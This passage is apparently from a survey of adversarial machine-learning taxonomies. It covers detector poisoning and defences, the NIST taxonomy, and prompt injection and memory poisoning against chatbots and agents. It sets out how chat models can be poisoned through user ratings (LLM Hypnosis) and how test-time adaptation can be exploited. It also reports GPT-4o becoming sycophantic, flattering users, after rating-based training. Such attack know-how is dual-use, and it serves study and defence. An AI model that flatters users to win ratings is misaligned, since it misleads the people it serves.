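m ≥ n(1 − D/(RT))^(−T) − n

With ten retrainings, the attacker in the example needs about 34,000 points instead of 19,000. With three or fewer retrainings, no number of points is enough. Every accepted point lies within R of the current mean, so a single retraining moves the mean by less than R, and an attacker with a distant target needs several retrainings.

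But a detector that is hard for an attacker to move also has trouble adapting to legitimate changes in traffic. Once it has 100,000 points, a new point shifts the mean by only about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between that point and the mean. If normal traffic drifts, the detector will lag further and further behind and raise false alarms. If normal traffic suddenly jumps outside the sphere, the detector will reject it and never learn from it. Kloft and Laskov consider unlimited memory unrealistic for this reason.

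Keeping all the data also helps very little against a target just outside the sphere. Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 ordinary requests to a real web server and 20 types of web server attack, which lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the sphere. With n = 1,000 and D = 0.18R, the two formulas give about 197 and 180 points.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data can do more. In the calculations so far, every new point came from the attacker. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, and that the rest are normal points scattered around the original mean. Each attack point pulls the current mean forward by R/n. Once the mean has moved by D, each normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when νR = (1 − ν)D, so on average the mean never moves further than

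D = Rν/(1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov prove this limit for the detector that gradually forgets. To move the mean by 3R, an attacker would have to supply more than 75 per cent of the new data. The attacks on the web server required much less, between 5 and 15 per cent of the traffic, though even this could be a lot on a busy site. For one attack, the formula predicted a minimum of 15.2 per cent. In a simulation, that attack failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16.

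The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the normal points. In practice, a sphere that has moved far enough will start to reject some of them, which increases the attacker's share of the points it still accepts. Kloft and Laskov suggest controlling the false alarm rate as a protection.

### Antidote

Rubinstein and colleagues kept the weekly retraining but changed how the detector learns. Their replacement, Antidote, looks for directions in which the data have a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. The median absolute deviation is the median of the values' distances from their median.

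The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. Changing the 5 to 500 raises the standard deviation to about 222 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. An attacker needs to control half of the values to change the median absolute deviation arbitrarily. Antidote also centres the data on a type of median and sets its alarm threshold from medians, so a few extreme measurements have little effect on either.

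On clean traffic Antidote performed almost as well as the original detector. With chaff from the locally informed attacker, about half as many floods escaped Antidote as escaped the original, and Antidote did better even when the chaff added only 5 per cent to traffic. The globally informed attack did the most damage to the original detector but the least to Antidote, partly because Nelson had optimised it against ordinary PCA. Random chaff worked better against Antidote because it shifted roughly half the measurements by the same amount, leaving the detector with two clusters that were hard to tell apart. An attack designed for Antidote might therefore do more damage than any of those tested, and Nelson lists the worst case as an open question.

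Antidote also changed the course of the Boiling Frog attack. At growth factors of 1.05 and 1.15, the share of floods that escaped detection peaked after a few weeks and then fell. As the chaff grew, Antidote detected more of it, the operator discarded more, and the next model trained on cleaner data, so retraining now helped the defender instead of the attacker. At 1.01 and 1.02, Antidote rejected only about 9 per cent of the chaff each week, and the share of missed floods rose slowly but was still below 20 per cent after ten weeks.

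### Combining several detectors

A defender can also run several detectors side by side. Barreno and colleagues suggest online prediction with experts, a form of the iterated game in which the defender combines the predictions of several models, called experts. After each round, the defender learns the correct answer and adjusts each expert's weight according to how well it has done. The experts for a network monitor might include the weekly PCA detector, Antidote, and a model that the operator trained once on clean traffic and never updated. If an attack succeeds, the defender can add an expert designed to catch it.

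The defender's regret with respect to expert j, after K rounds, is

R_j = Σ [ℓ(y, ŷ) − ℓ(y, ŷ_j)]

The sum runs over the rounds, y is the correct answer, ŷ is the combined prediction, ŷ_j is the expert's prediction, and ℓ is the loss from a wrong answer. In suitable versions of the game, some ways of adjusting the weights make the average regret, R_j/K, approach zero or less for every expert. Even if an attacker chooses the data, the defender ends up doing almost as well as the best expert, without having to know in advance which one that is. A successful attack therefore has to work against all the experts.

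A defender can have low regret and still have a high error rate. If every expert has learned from the same chaff and misses the same flood, the defender misses it too and has no regret. The experts need to fail in different ways, for instance because they use different features or training data.

The guarantee also applies to the total over many rounds, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. If the defender picks an expert at random each round, with probabilities given by the weights, and each error counts as a loss of 1, a standard bound on the expected regret over K rounds with M experts is √((K/2) ln M). For a year of five-minute measurements, or about 105,000 rounds, and ten experts, the bound is about 348 more errors than the best expert makes. That is a third of one per cent of the measurements, but one of those errors could be the flood. The defender can assign a larger loss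 to missed floods, but the bound then grows in proportion.

The method also needs the correct answer after every round. Somebody can eventually check whether an email was spam, but the Abilene detector receives no labels, as Huang and colleagues note. An operator who investigated the alarms would still learn nothing about floods the detector had missed. If the operator used the detector's own classifications as the correct answers, accepted chaff would count as normal traffic, and the experts that had accepted it would gain weight.

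## How the distinction became one between training-time and test-time attacks

The Berkeley terms describe what an attack changes. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers who borrowed them increasingly used "causative" to mean "at training time" and "exploratory" to mean "at test time". The meaning changed gradually, and several authors used both senses in the same text.

### Design and operation

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) kept the original sense. It defines a causative attack as one that undermines the learning algorithm and so causes later misclassifications, and an exploratory attack as one that exploits knowledge of the trained classifier "without affecting the learning algorithm".

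They also kept apart two distinctions that later authors tended to merge. They distinguished design, when engineers build and test a classifier, from operation, when it works in a real environment. Separately, they distinguished training data from testing data (the Berkeley group's evaluation data). Both kinds of data occur in both periods:

| | Training data | Testing data |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Data from which the learner builds the first classifier | Data set aside to evaluate that classifier |
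| Operation | Data collected in use to retrain the classifier | Data that the classifier labels in use |

The mail that SpamBayes receives during the week starts in the bottom right-hand cell. When the organisation retrains the filter, the same mail also enters the bottom left-hand cell.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli's framework covers attacks on classifiers in operation. They note that an attacker can reach the training data only if the operator retrains the classifier online. Sorting by stage would put all these attacks in one class, but the influence axis still separates the causative ones from the exploratory ones.

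Their mathematical model works the same way. Training and testing data have separate distributions, p_tr and p_ts. Both equal the distribution of the clean design data, p_D, except where an attack changes them. An exploratory attack can change only p_ts, while a causative attack changes p_tr and may change p_ts as well. This distinction does not depend on the order in which the data arrive.

### From effect to phase

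The same three researchers defined the terms differently in a chapter they wrote with five others that year. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) calls an attack causative if it "aims to undermine learning" and exploratory if it "targets the classification phase". The co-authors included Nelson and Rubinstein, who had worked on the Berkeley attacks, so the different definition was not simply a misreading by outsiders.

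The new definition of "exploratory" is based on a phase instead of an effect, but the chapter's examples still depend on the effect. In one of them, an attacker wants private information about the people who wrote the files that a PDF malware detector trained on. The attacker plants malicious PDFs with features that identify a particular author, then checks whether the detector flags other PDFs with those features. Biggio, Corona and colleagues class this attack as causative, but they class similar checks without planted files as exploratory. The checks happen after training in both cases, so only the planted files distinguish the two attacks.

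They also describe how a spammer might write "che4p" for "cheap" to get past a filter. The filter's designer then retrains it on such messages, and "che4p" becomes a sign of spam. The message was aimed at the classification phase but ended up changing the filter. By the chapter's definition, the attack is still exploratory because the sender was not trying to influence training.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) organised *SoK*, their survey of the field, by phase. They treat a machine-learning system as a pipeline with a training phase and an inference phase, in which the model answers new inputs, and ask what an attacker can do in each. They equate attacks at inference time with exploratory attacks, which "do not tamper with the targeted model". In their account, inference begins once training is complete and the model's parameters are fixed, so by definition an attack at inference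 time can't change the model.

Papernot and colleagues class attacks on models that keep learning as training attacks. One of their examples is Kloft and Laskov's attack on a detector that retrains on recent data, and they warn that online learning often makes a system easier to poison. Yet they describe the attacker as submitting these inputs "at runtime", a term they use elsewhere for inference time. Although their phases are named for times, they classified these attacks by what the inputs do, so they reach the same result as the influence axis.

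Sorting by phase can also give a different result for a system that learns only once, if the attacker spies on its training instead of altering it. Papernot and colleagues count merely reading the training data as an attack on training, arguably the weakest kind. An attacker who obtains a copy can train a substitute model and try out inputs on it before sending them to the real system. The real model does not change, so this attack is exploratory in Berkeley terms, and the 2006 definition mentions "offline analysis".

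### A change with practical consequences

In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) credit the Berkeley group's 2006 paper with the taxonomy but explain it in terms of time. In their summary, causative attacks act on training data, and exploratory attacks "affect the model at test time". Taken literally, this contradicts the original definition, in which an exploratory attack does not change the model. They define exploratory attacks more carefully in their table, as attacks that affect test-time data.

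The difference hardly matters for their own experiments, in which they attack classifiers that are already trained, including some on Google's cloud prediction service. Their simulated attacker sends test inputs, learns from the answers which ones the classifier accepts, and then produces malicious inputs that the classifier also accepts.

But the difference affects Sethi and Kantardzic's advice. They write that defenders can prevent causative attacks by curating the training data and protecting it with authentication and encryption. They consider exploratory attacks harder to stop because they arrive through the same channel as ordinary users' input. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes and the chaff on Abilene were causative, yet they arrived through that channel too. Curation can help against such attacks, as RONI did against the dictionary attack, but encrypting the stored mail does not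 help, because the filter itself adds the attacker's next message to the store.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, still defines influence by what the attacker can manipulate. An attack is causative if the attacker can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if the attacker can manipulate only test data. Biggio and Roli add that these scenarios are "more commonly known as poisoning and evasion attacks". Elsewhere they place poisoning at training time and evasion at test time, and they describe the 2006 paper as having categorised attacks "both at training and at test time". Together, these statements equate causative attacks with training-time attacks and exploratory attacks with test-time attacks.

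"Evasion" is narrower than "exploratory", which also covers probing a model or extracting private data from it. Biggio and Roli discuss such attacks separately, as ways of gaining knowledge about a classifier or its users. "Training time" suggests a period that ends before use begins, but SpamBayes and the Abilene detector continued to be trained while in use.

The systems researchers studied had changed too. Biggio and Roli trace the surge of interest in the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to an image can fool a deep neural network. Much of the work that followed was about image classifiers that are trained once and then stay fixed. For such models, evasion and poisoning are classified the same way under either sense of the distinction, which probably made the change in meaning easy to miss.

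### The NIST taxonomy

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) to give the field a common vocabulary. The report classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker mounts the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by influence.

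For predictive systems, such as spam filters, they distinguish a training stage from a deployment stage. They place poisoning in the training stage, and evasion and privacy attacks in the deployment stage. They classify an attack by when the attacker acts, even if the damage comes later. They note that people usually feel the effects of an availability attack during deployment, even if the attacker acted during training.

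Generative systems, such as chatbots, have the same two stages. Training consists of pre-training on very large amounts of data, much of it from the web, and then fine-tuning for particular purposes. The main attack in deployment is prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies instructions that override the developer's. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. In an indirect injection, a third party hides the instructions in a web page or document that the model processes for a user.

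The wording leaves some doubt about how to classify attacks on a filter that is retrained. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems by the "stage of the learning process when the attack is mounted", but attacks on generative systems by the stage they target. Someone who sends a dictionary attack mounts it against a working filter but targets the next training run. Vassilev and colleagues count the 2008 poisoning of spam classifiers among the first poisoning attacks, and they place poisoning in the training stage, so in practice they classify by target.

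On that reading, a training stage begins whenever the learner reads data, even if people are using the system at the time. The stage axis then sorts the attacks on SpamBayes and the Abilene detector the same way the influence axis does. But the descriptions of the two stages fit a system that finishes learning before it is used, since in the deployment stage "the ML model is already trained". The accompanying list of learning methods includes reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and federated learning (in which many participants train one model together), but not online learning.

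### What the attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues recover part of the influence axis in their lists of attacker capabilities. The right-hand column below adds the Berkeley question to those lists:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Does it change what the system has learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or alter training examples | Yes |
| Model control | Alter the model's parameters | Yes |
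| Source code control | Alter the code of the learning algorithm | It can |
| Testing data control | Alter inputs to a deployed model | Not by itself |
| Query access | Send inputs and see the answers | Not by itself |
| Resource control | Alter documents or web pages that the model reads in use | Depends on what the system keeps |

They also list a restriction called label limit, under which attackers can supply training examples but can't choose the labels. The SpamBayes attacker works under this restriction.

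These lists are more detailed than the influence axis. They separate an attacker who plants training examples from one who alters the parameters directly, for instance by publishing a corrupted model for others to build on. Like the Berkeley games, they describe what the attacker can reach.

But a list of capabilities, unlike the iterated Berkeley game, doesn't show how one capability can turn into another. A defender who checked the NIST list once, before releasing a spam filter, might record only that spammers have testing data control, and miss the training data control they gain when the filter retrains.

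### Stored documents and agent memory

Resource control is the hardest capability to place on the influence axis. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which many chatbots use, the system searches a store of documents before answering and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. An attacker can poison this store. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this as a technique of indirect prompt injection, which puts it in the deployment stage, although they describe poisoning in general as a training-stage attack. One method they mention, Phantom, requires only one planted document.

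Suppose a shop's chatbot retrieves passages from a collection of help pages, and an attacker gets a false refund policy into the collection. The model's parameters stay the same, so the attack is exploratory by the Berkeley definition. But customers who ask about refunds may now receive the attacker's answer, so the attack passes the carry-over test, as did the forged intrusions that put an innocent machine on a list of blocked addresses.

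Resource control also covers a web page that the chatbot reads once, for one customer, and then discards. The planted refund policy involves the same capability and the same stage, so neither distinguishes the two attacks. The boundary between them is not perfectly sharp, because a chatbot that searches the web may fetch the same hostile page for thousands of customers. Even then, the chatbot keeps nothing from one question to the next.

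An agent's memory raises the same problem, since the agent keeps text from one session and reads it in a later one. In their section on agents, Vassilev and colleagues mention memory only as a feature of some agents. They write that agents can be vulnerable to many of the attacks on generative systems, including direct and indirect prompt injection. If an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory, the attack would therefore most naturally count as a deployment-stage prompt injection.

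On 9 November 2026, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) released a draft of a newer edition, NIST SP 2400-102e2026, which is open for public comment until 18 December. Its abstract still lists "life cycle stages of attack" among the elements of the taxonomy. NIST's announcement (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems. Unlike the 2025 edition, the draft has a separate index for these attacks.

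Two other lists treat memory poisoning as an attack in its own right. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a top ten of security risks for agents. According to *OWASP ASI06* (2026), a guide by the software company Vectorize, the sixth entry is "Memory and Context Poisoning" and covers hostile content in any store that an agent keeps, including RAG databases and conversation history. Prompt injection is on a different OWASP list, for language models. Vectorize explains the difference by persistence, since an ordinary injection loses its effect when the session ends, while poisoned memory can affect what the agent does weeks later. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by the attacker's goal. In autumn 2025 it added "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with memory as a subtype,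 under persistence, which also includes poisoning training data. The stages in the 2025 NIST report instead group planted memories with passing injections and separate them from poisoned training data.

### The case for sorting by stage

The stage axis helps identify who can prevent an attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that with generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. A shop that builds its chatbot on another company's model usually can't inspect the model's training data, but it controls its own help pages.

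For example, some publishers release a training set as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace their contents. The publisher can guard against this by releasing a cryptographic hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of each file, so the company that downloads the data can check that nothing has changed. The shop cannot make that check, and it may not be able to repair the model afterwards, because some planted faults survive further fine-tuning. On the influence axis, an attack on the original web data and an attack on the shop's own fine-tuning data are both causative, although different organisations would have to prevent them.

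Stages also help with planning tests. In the life cycle that Vassilev and colleagues describe, developers evaluate a model after training it and before giving the public broad access. They warn that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at only one moment. Its results may go out of date when attackers invent new methods, the developer collects more data, or the model becomes more capable, so they suggest continuing to test after release.

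The stage axis also has the advantage that an operator responding to an incident can apply it immediately, by looking up in a log when a message arrived. Finding out whether the message changed the model may require training a second model without it and comparing the two, much as RONI does. There may also be no change to find until the model is next retrained.

Still, the stage of an attack does not determine who should defend against it. Direct prompt injection happens during deployment, but Vassilev and colleagues list defences against it that begin in pre-training. A developer can train the model to resist such attacks, and experts can look for weaknesses before release. After release, the operator can filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit the number of queries or ban abusive users.

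Sorting attacks by stage also helps assign responsibility only when different people are in charge of each stage. In the SpamBayes example, the same organisation runs the filter and retrains it on the mail it filters, so naming the stage of a successful dictionary attack does not narrow down who could have stopped it.

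## A chat model updated from its users' ratings

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A user who clicks one chooses the label for text the model wrote, whereas the SpamBayes attacker writes the message but can't choose its label.

### From a rating to an update

A rating gives the developer a prompt x, an answer y, and a record of whether the user liked the answer. The most direct way to use this data is to train the chat model on it. One method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), compares the model in training with the model it started from:

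r(x, y) = ln [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

In KTO, r = ln(P/P₀), where P is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and P₀ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer. KTO adjusts the model's weights to increase σ(β(r − z)) for an answer with a thumbs-up and σ(β(z − r)) for one with a thumbs-down. Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, z estimates how far the model has moved overall, and β controls how quickly the gains level off. With z = 0 and β = 0.1, making a liked answer a thousand times more probable than it was under the starting model raises σ(β(r − z)) from 0.5 to 0.67.

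Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt. It increases σ(β[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]), where y₁ is the answer the user preferred.

Both methods change weights that the model uses for every prompt and every user. Making an answer more probable after one prompt can therefore make similar answers more probable after others.

Developers can also use ratings indirectly, by training a second model to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can attach a heart to an answer, and about 0.1 per cent of answers get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. The chat model then wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one. The researchers also used separate rewards for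 helpfulness and safety to keep the model balanced.

Because hearts are so rare, Han and colleagues made them 10 per cent of the training examples. An answer with a heart was about 110 times as likely to enter the training set as one without, which gives a lot of influence to anyone who gives many hearts. They mention that feedback is occasionally adversarial. They tried filtering out unsafe examples, found that it helped only slightly, and kept the adversarial ones, relying on the safety reward instead.

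### An attack through the rating button

Hilel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed how an ordinary user can attack a chat model by sending prompts and rating answers, without being able to edit the answers, the training set or the weights. Because users can rate only what the model has written, the attacker's prompt makes it choose at random between an ordinary answer and one that contains a false claim. The attacker then gives the false answer a thumbs-up or the ordinary one a thumbs-down.

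One of the false claims in the experiments was that Apple had cancelled a new iPhone. A rating meant to spread it would go through the loop like this, where f(k) is the current model:

| Step | What happens | Attacker and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The attacker asks about Apple in a way that makes the false report a possible answer | The attacker acts |
| Sampled answers | f(k) gives the false report on some attempts and an ordinary answer on others | Only the attacker sees them |
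| Rating | The attacker gives the false report a thumbs-up | The attacker acts for the last time |
| Batch | The developer collects the rating along with other users' ratings | No effect yet |
| Update | H trains f(k+1) on the batch | The weights change |
| Another user's answer | A stranger asks about Apple, and f(k+1) may repeat the false report | The effect appears |

The first two steps on their own are exploratory, because the attacker gets a false answer and nobody else's answers change. The attack becomes causative when the developer updates the model on the rating. If the developer removes the rating from the batch, the attack remains an attempted causative attack, like a dictionary message that RONI rejects.

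### The delay before the update

The time between a rating and its effect on the model varies widely. OpenAI released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in the year after launch, or one every two or three months. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can turn users' responses into a new version of its model Composer in about five hours.

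On the stage axis, the rating belongs to deployment if we go by when the attacker acts, and to training if we go by what the attack targets. NIST's 2025 taxonomy uses both wordings. Shortening the delay from three months to five hours doesn't settle which stage the rating belongs to. On the influence axis, the attack is causative whatever the delay, as long as the update learns from the rating.

The delay does matter in practice. An operator who finds a false answer may have to search months of old conversations for its cause, and the attacker's account may no longer exist. But the delay also gives the developer time to inspect the batch and test the new model before anyone uses it. Jackson and colleagues run evaluations before each release. These can catch a general decline, but they would probably miss one false claim about one company, much as RONI's quiz set missed the focused attack.

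### What the poisoned ratings changed

Hilel and colleagues generated the poisoned ratings with scripts rather than attacking a live service. They mixed these ratings with ordinary preference data and used them to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a model of about 7 billion parameters, mainly with KTO. Poisoned items usually made up 10, 30 or 40 per cent of training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions that set a false claim against an ordinary answer. A few hundred poisoned items were enough for a measurable effect, and the attack still worked when ordinary ratings outnumbered poisoned ones by orders of magnitude.

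The claims were about invented animals and false financial news, such as an emergency rise in interest rates. In another experiment, a few hundred poisoned ratings made the model more likely to write code that skipped a security check. The model's general abilities stayed about the same, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the attack.

The researchers also repeated the basic experiments with DPO. The abstract of the revised *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effects persisted under both methods, so the weakness isn't specific to KTO.

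A multiple-choice question already contains the false claim, so a model can prefer the claim there without ever producing it unprompted. Hilel and colleagues also asked open-ended questions and had another language model judge the answers. But they trained the model differently for that test, with a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep KTO from making it collapse. The multiple-choice results therefore don't establish how often the same model would make the claim unprompted.

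*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that when an attacker with direct control of the training data poisoned 10 per cent of the preference pairs, DPO taught the models to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs. The preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote for new prompts, possibly because DPO rewards a relative preference. Suppose the false answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the ordinary answer with a probability of one in a thousand. If training makes the false answer a hundred times more likely and the ordinary one a hundred times less likely, the model prefers the false answer by ten to one but writes it only once in 10,000 attempts.

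The appendices to *LLM Hypnosis* describe the poisoned examples in two ways. In one, the false answer follows a plain question, and in the other it follows the attacker's special prompt. The second fits the threat model better, because a plain question would not normally produce the false answer. It is also the harder test, since a model trained on the special prompt has to give the false answer to plain questions.

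It is unclear how well the attack would work on a large commercial chatbot. Hilel and colleagues' tests included two factual prompts, four false headlines and one kind of insecure code, and they note that commercial providers may already filter out such ratings. Dilution may also weaken the attack, since 200 poisoned ratings would be 10 per cent of a training set of 2,000 but only 0.2 per cent of the 100,000 answers with hearts in Meta's training set. A reward model adds another obstacle. Han and colleagues found that theirs was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it might not pick up one false claim from the ratings, though it would not penalise the claim either. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference data has a less direct and less predictable effect on a model than numerical rewards do. The experiments establish that ratings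 alone can change what a model tells other people, but not how many ratings an attacker would need against a real service.

### Ratings without an attacker

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

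OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this signal and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report on a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift the ratings caused.

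The company's checks had a related weakness. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included their ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a test based on their ratings will favour it too. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

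Meta's experiment isolates the effect of ratings better, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chat model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the moderate version received 9.7 per cent more hearts and the aggressive version 28 per cent more. The aggressive version also scored lower on helpfulness and said goodbye too often. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and the model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to people who were still talking. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one.

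Those goodbyes pass the carry-over test because they reached people who had never given a heart to anything. The influence was therefore causative, but it was not an attack because nobody was attacking the model.

Honest feedback can do more serious damage if a system misreads it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran simulations in which small models did online shopping and customer service tasks by day and retrained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one shopping experiment, a separate model judged each attempt from the simulated user's reaction and mistook polite thanks for success. Three of the five runs collapsed after the shopping model trained on failed attempts on the first night. In the customer service tasks, the customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. A later version of the judge read their reactions correctly,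 but 80 per cent of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Twitter and other services, in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. People often describe Tay as a bot that learned bigotry from its users. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, copied from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, treats the incident as poisoning.

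Microsoft encouraged this reading in its first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016): "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But CNN (2016) reported that Tay would also repeat anything a user told it to repeat. The Verge's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, drew on a search of more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and attributed many of the worst to such requests. Repeating a sentence on request changes one reply but not the model, so by the carry-over test such a request is an exploratory attack, however many people see the tweet.

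Some of Tay's offensive tweets were not copies. An account in the AI Incident Database claims that Tay also absorbed language from trolls and repeated it unprompted, for example when a user asked an innocent question about the comedian Ricky Gervais. That would be carry-over if the trolls' messages caused the answer. But Tay might have given the same answer at launch, because of the data it had trained on before release. To find out, someone would have to put the same question to a copy of Tay saved at launch and to a copy saved after a day of the trolls' messages.

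Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not identify it. The public evidence therefore shows an exploratory attack but leaves open whether there was also a causative one. Classifying the copied tweets by stage puts them under deployment and requires no evidence about how Tay worked, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft had to repair the model or only switch off a function.

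### Who is behind the ratings

Suppose a chatbot receives 200 thumbs-up ratings for answers that recommend an unusual treatment for a rare disease. The ratings might come from patients who found that the treatment helped, from members of a campaign who agreed to promote it, or from one seller with 200 accounts. If the prompts, answers and ratings are the same, H produces the same model in all three cases. Neither the influence axis nor the stage axis can distinguish them.

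Some researchers regard the campaign as a legitimate tactic. Hardt and colleagues formalized "algorithmic collective action" in 2023, and *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes the idea as a small, coordinated group steering a system in its own favour by planting or erasing signals in the data. In one experiment in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), adding a song to playlists in the training data made a recommendation model suggest that song more often, while largely preserving its other recommendations. Changing a single playlist had little effect. The thesis distinguishes this strategy from typical data poisoning, although both change the data the model learns from.

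Unlike a seller with 200 accounts, a campaign has to persuade people to take part. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free-riding among the classic problems of collective action, since people can benefit from a campaign without joining it.

Other raters misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies these raters and distinguishes them from adversaries who corrupt data. The authors prove that in the worst case, a single such rater can make one existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

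Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method that removes every incentive to exaggerate achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit for k raters, so with ten raters it could lose nine tenths. This is because such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. As a compromise, they take the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which under some further assumptions leaves raters little to gain from exaggerating.

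A median limits the seller's influence only if the developer can tell that the 200 accounts belong to one person. It also limits the influence of honest patients with a rare disease, because they will always be a minority of users. To treat the seller and the patients differently, a developer needs information that the ratings don't contain, such as who owns the accounts and whether the treatment works.

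## An image classifier that adapts to the inputs it is given

Some image classifiers update even faster than Cursor's coding model. They adjust themselves after receiving a set of images and before labelling them, so the same images are both training data and queries.

Operators use classifiers that adapt to their inputs because the images a deployed model receives often differ from those it was trained on. A classifier trained on clear photographs of traffic signs will make more mistakes in fog, and nobody can collect labelled examples of every kind of weather in advance. Test-time adaptation changes the deployed model using the incoming images, without labels.

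### How the classifier adjusts itself

Most of these methods rely on batch normalisation, a step that many image networks repeat at each layer. It turns a number z, computed from an image, into

z′ = γ(z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of z over many images, γ and β are weights learned in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A conventional classifier uses the μ and σ² it recorded in training, which no longer match the images if fog has shifted all the values of z.

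The simplest remedy, test-time batch normalisation, recalculates μ and σ² from each incoming batch and leaves the weights alone. TENT, a widely used method, also adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which makes the predictions more confident. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, explain that TENT labels a batch using the new statistics but the old γ and β, and the updated γ and β take effect from the next batch. Each batch therefore influences its own labels through the statistics and later labels through γ and β.

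Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, measured the benefit on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, degraded by noise, blur, snow and similar effects. At the heaviest level of degradation, the error rate was 44 per cent for a fixed model and 20 per cent with TENT.

### Two inputs that change a third

A toy classifier shows the weakness. It receives single numbers and answers "yes" to any that exceeds the mean of its batch. The mean was 0.3 in training, but values have since drifted upwards, and a batch of eight ordinary inputs now looks like this:

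0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0

Their mean is 0.5, so the input of 1.0 gets "yes". An attacker then adds two inputs of 4.5 to the batch. The mean of the ten is

(8 × 0.5 + 2 × 4.5) / 10 = 1.3

and the input of 1.0 gets "no", although nobody has altered it. The inputs of 0.6 and 0.9 also change from "yes" to "no". A single attacker input would be enough if it were larger than 5.

### The attack on real classifiers

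In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) carried out this kind of attack on image networks. The attacker wants the network to give one image in a batch of 200 a specific wrong label, and can add a few images to the batch but can't alter that image. The attacker calculates how each pixel of the added images affects the target image's label, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats.

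Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C and two harder collections, CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) and ImageNet-C (1,000 classes). The table gives the range of success rates across the six methods:

| Attacker's share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | – | – | 58–81% |
| 5% | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
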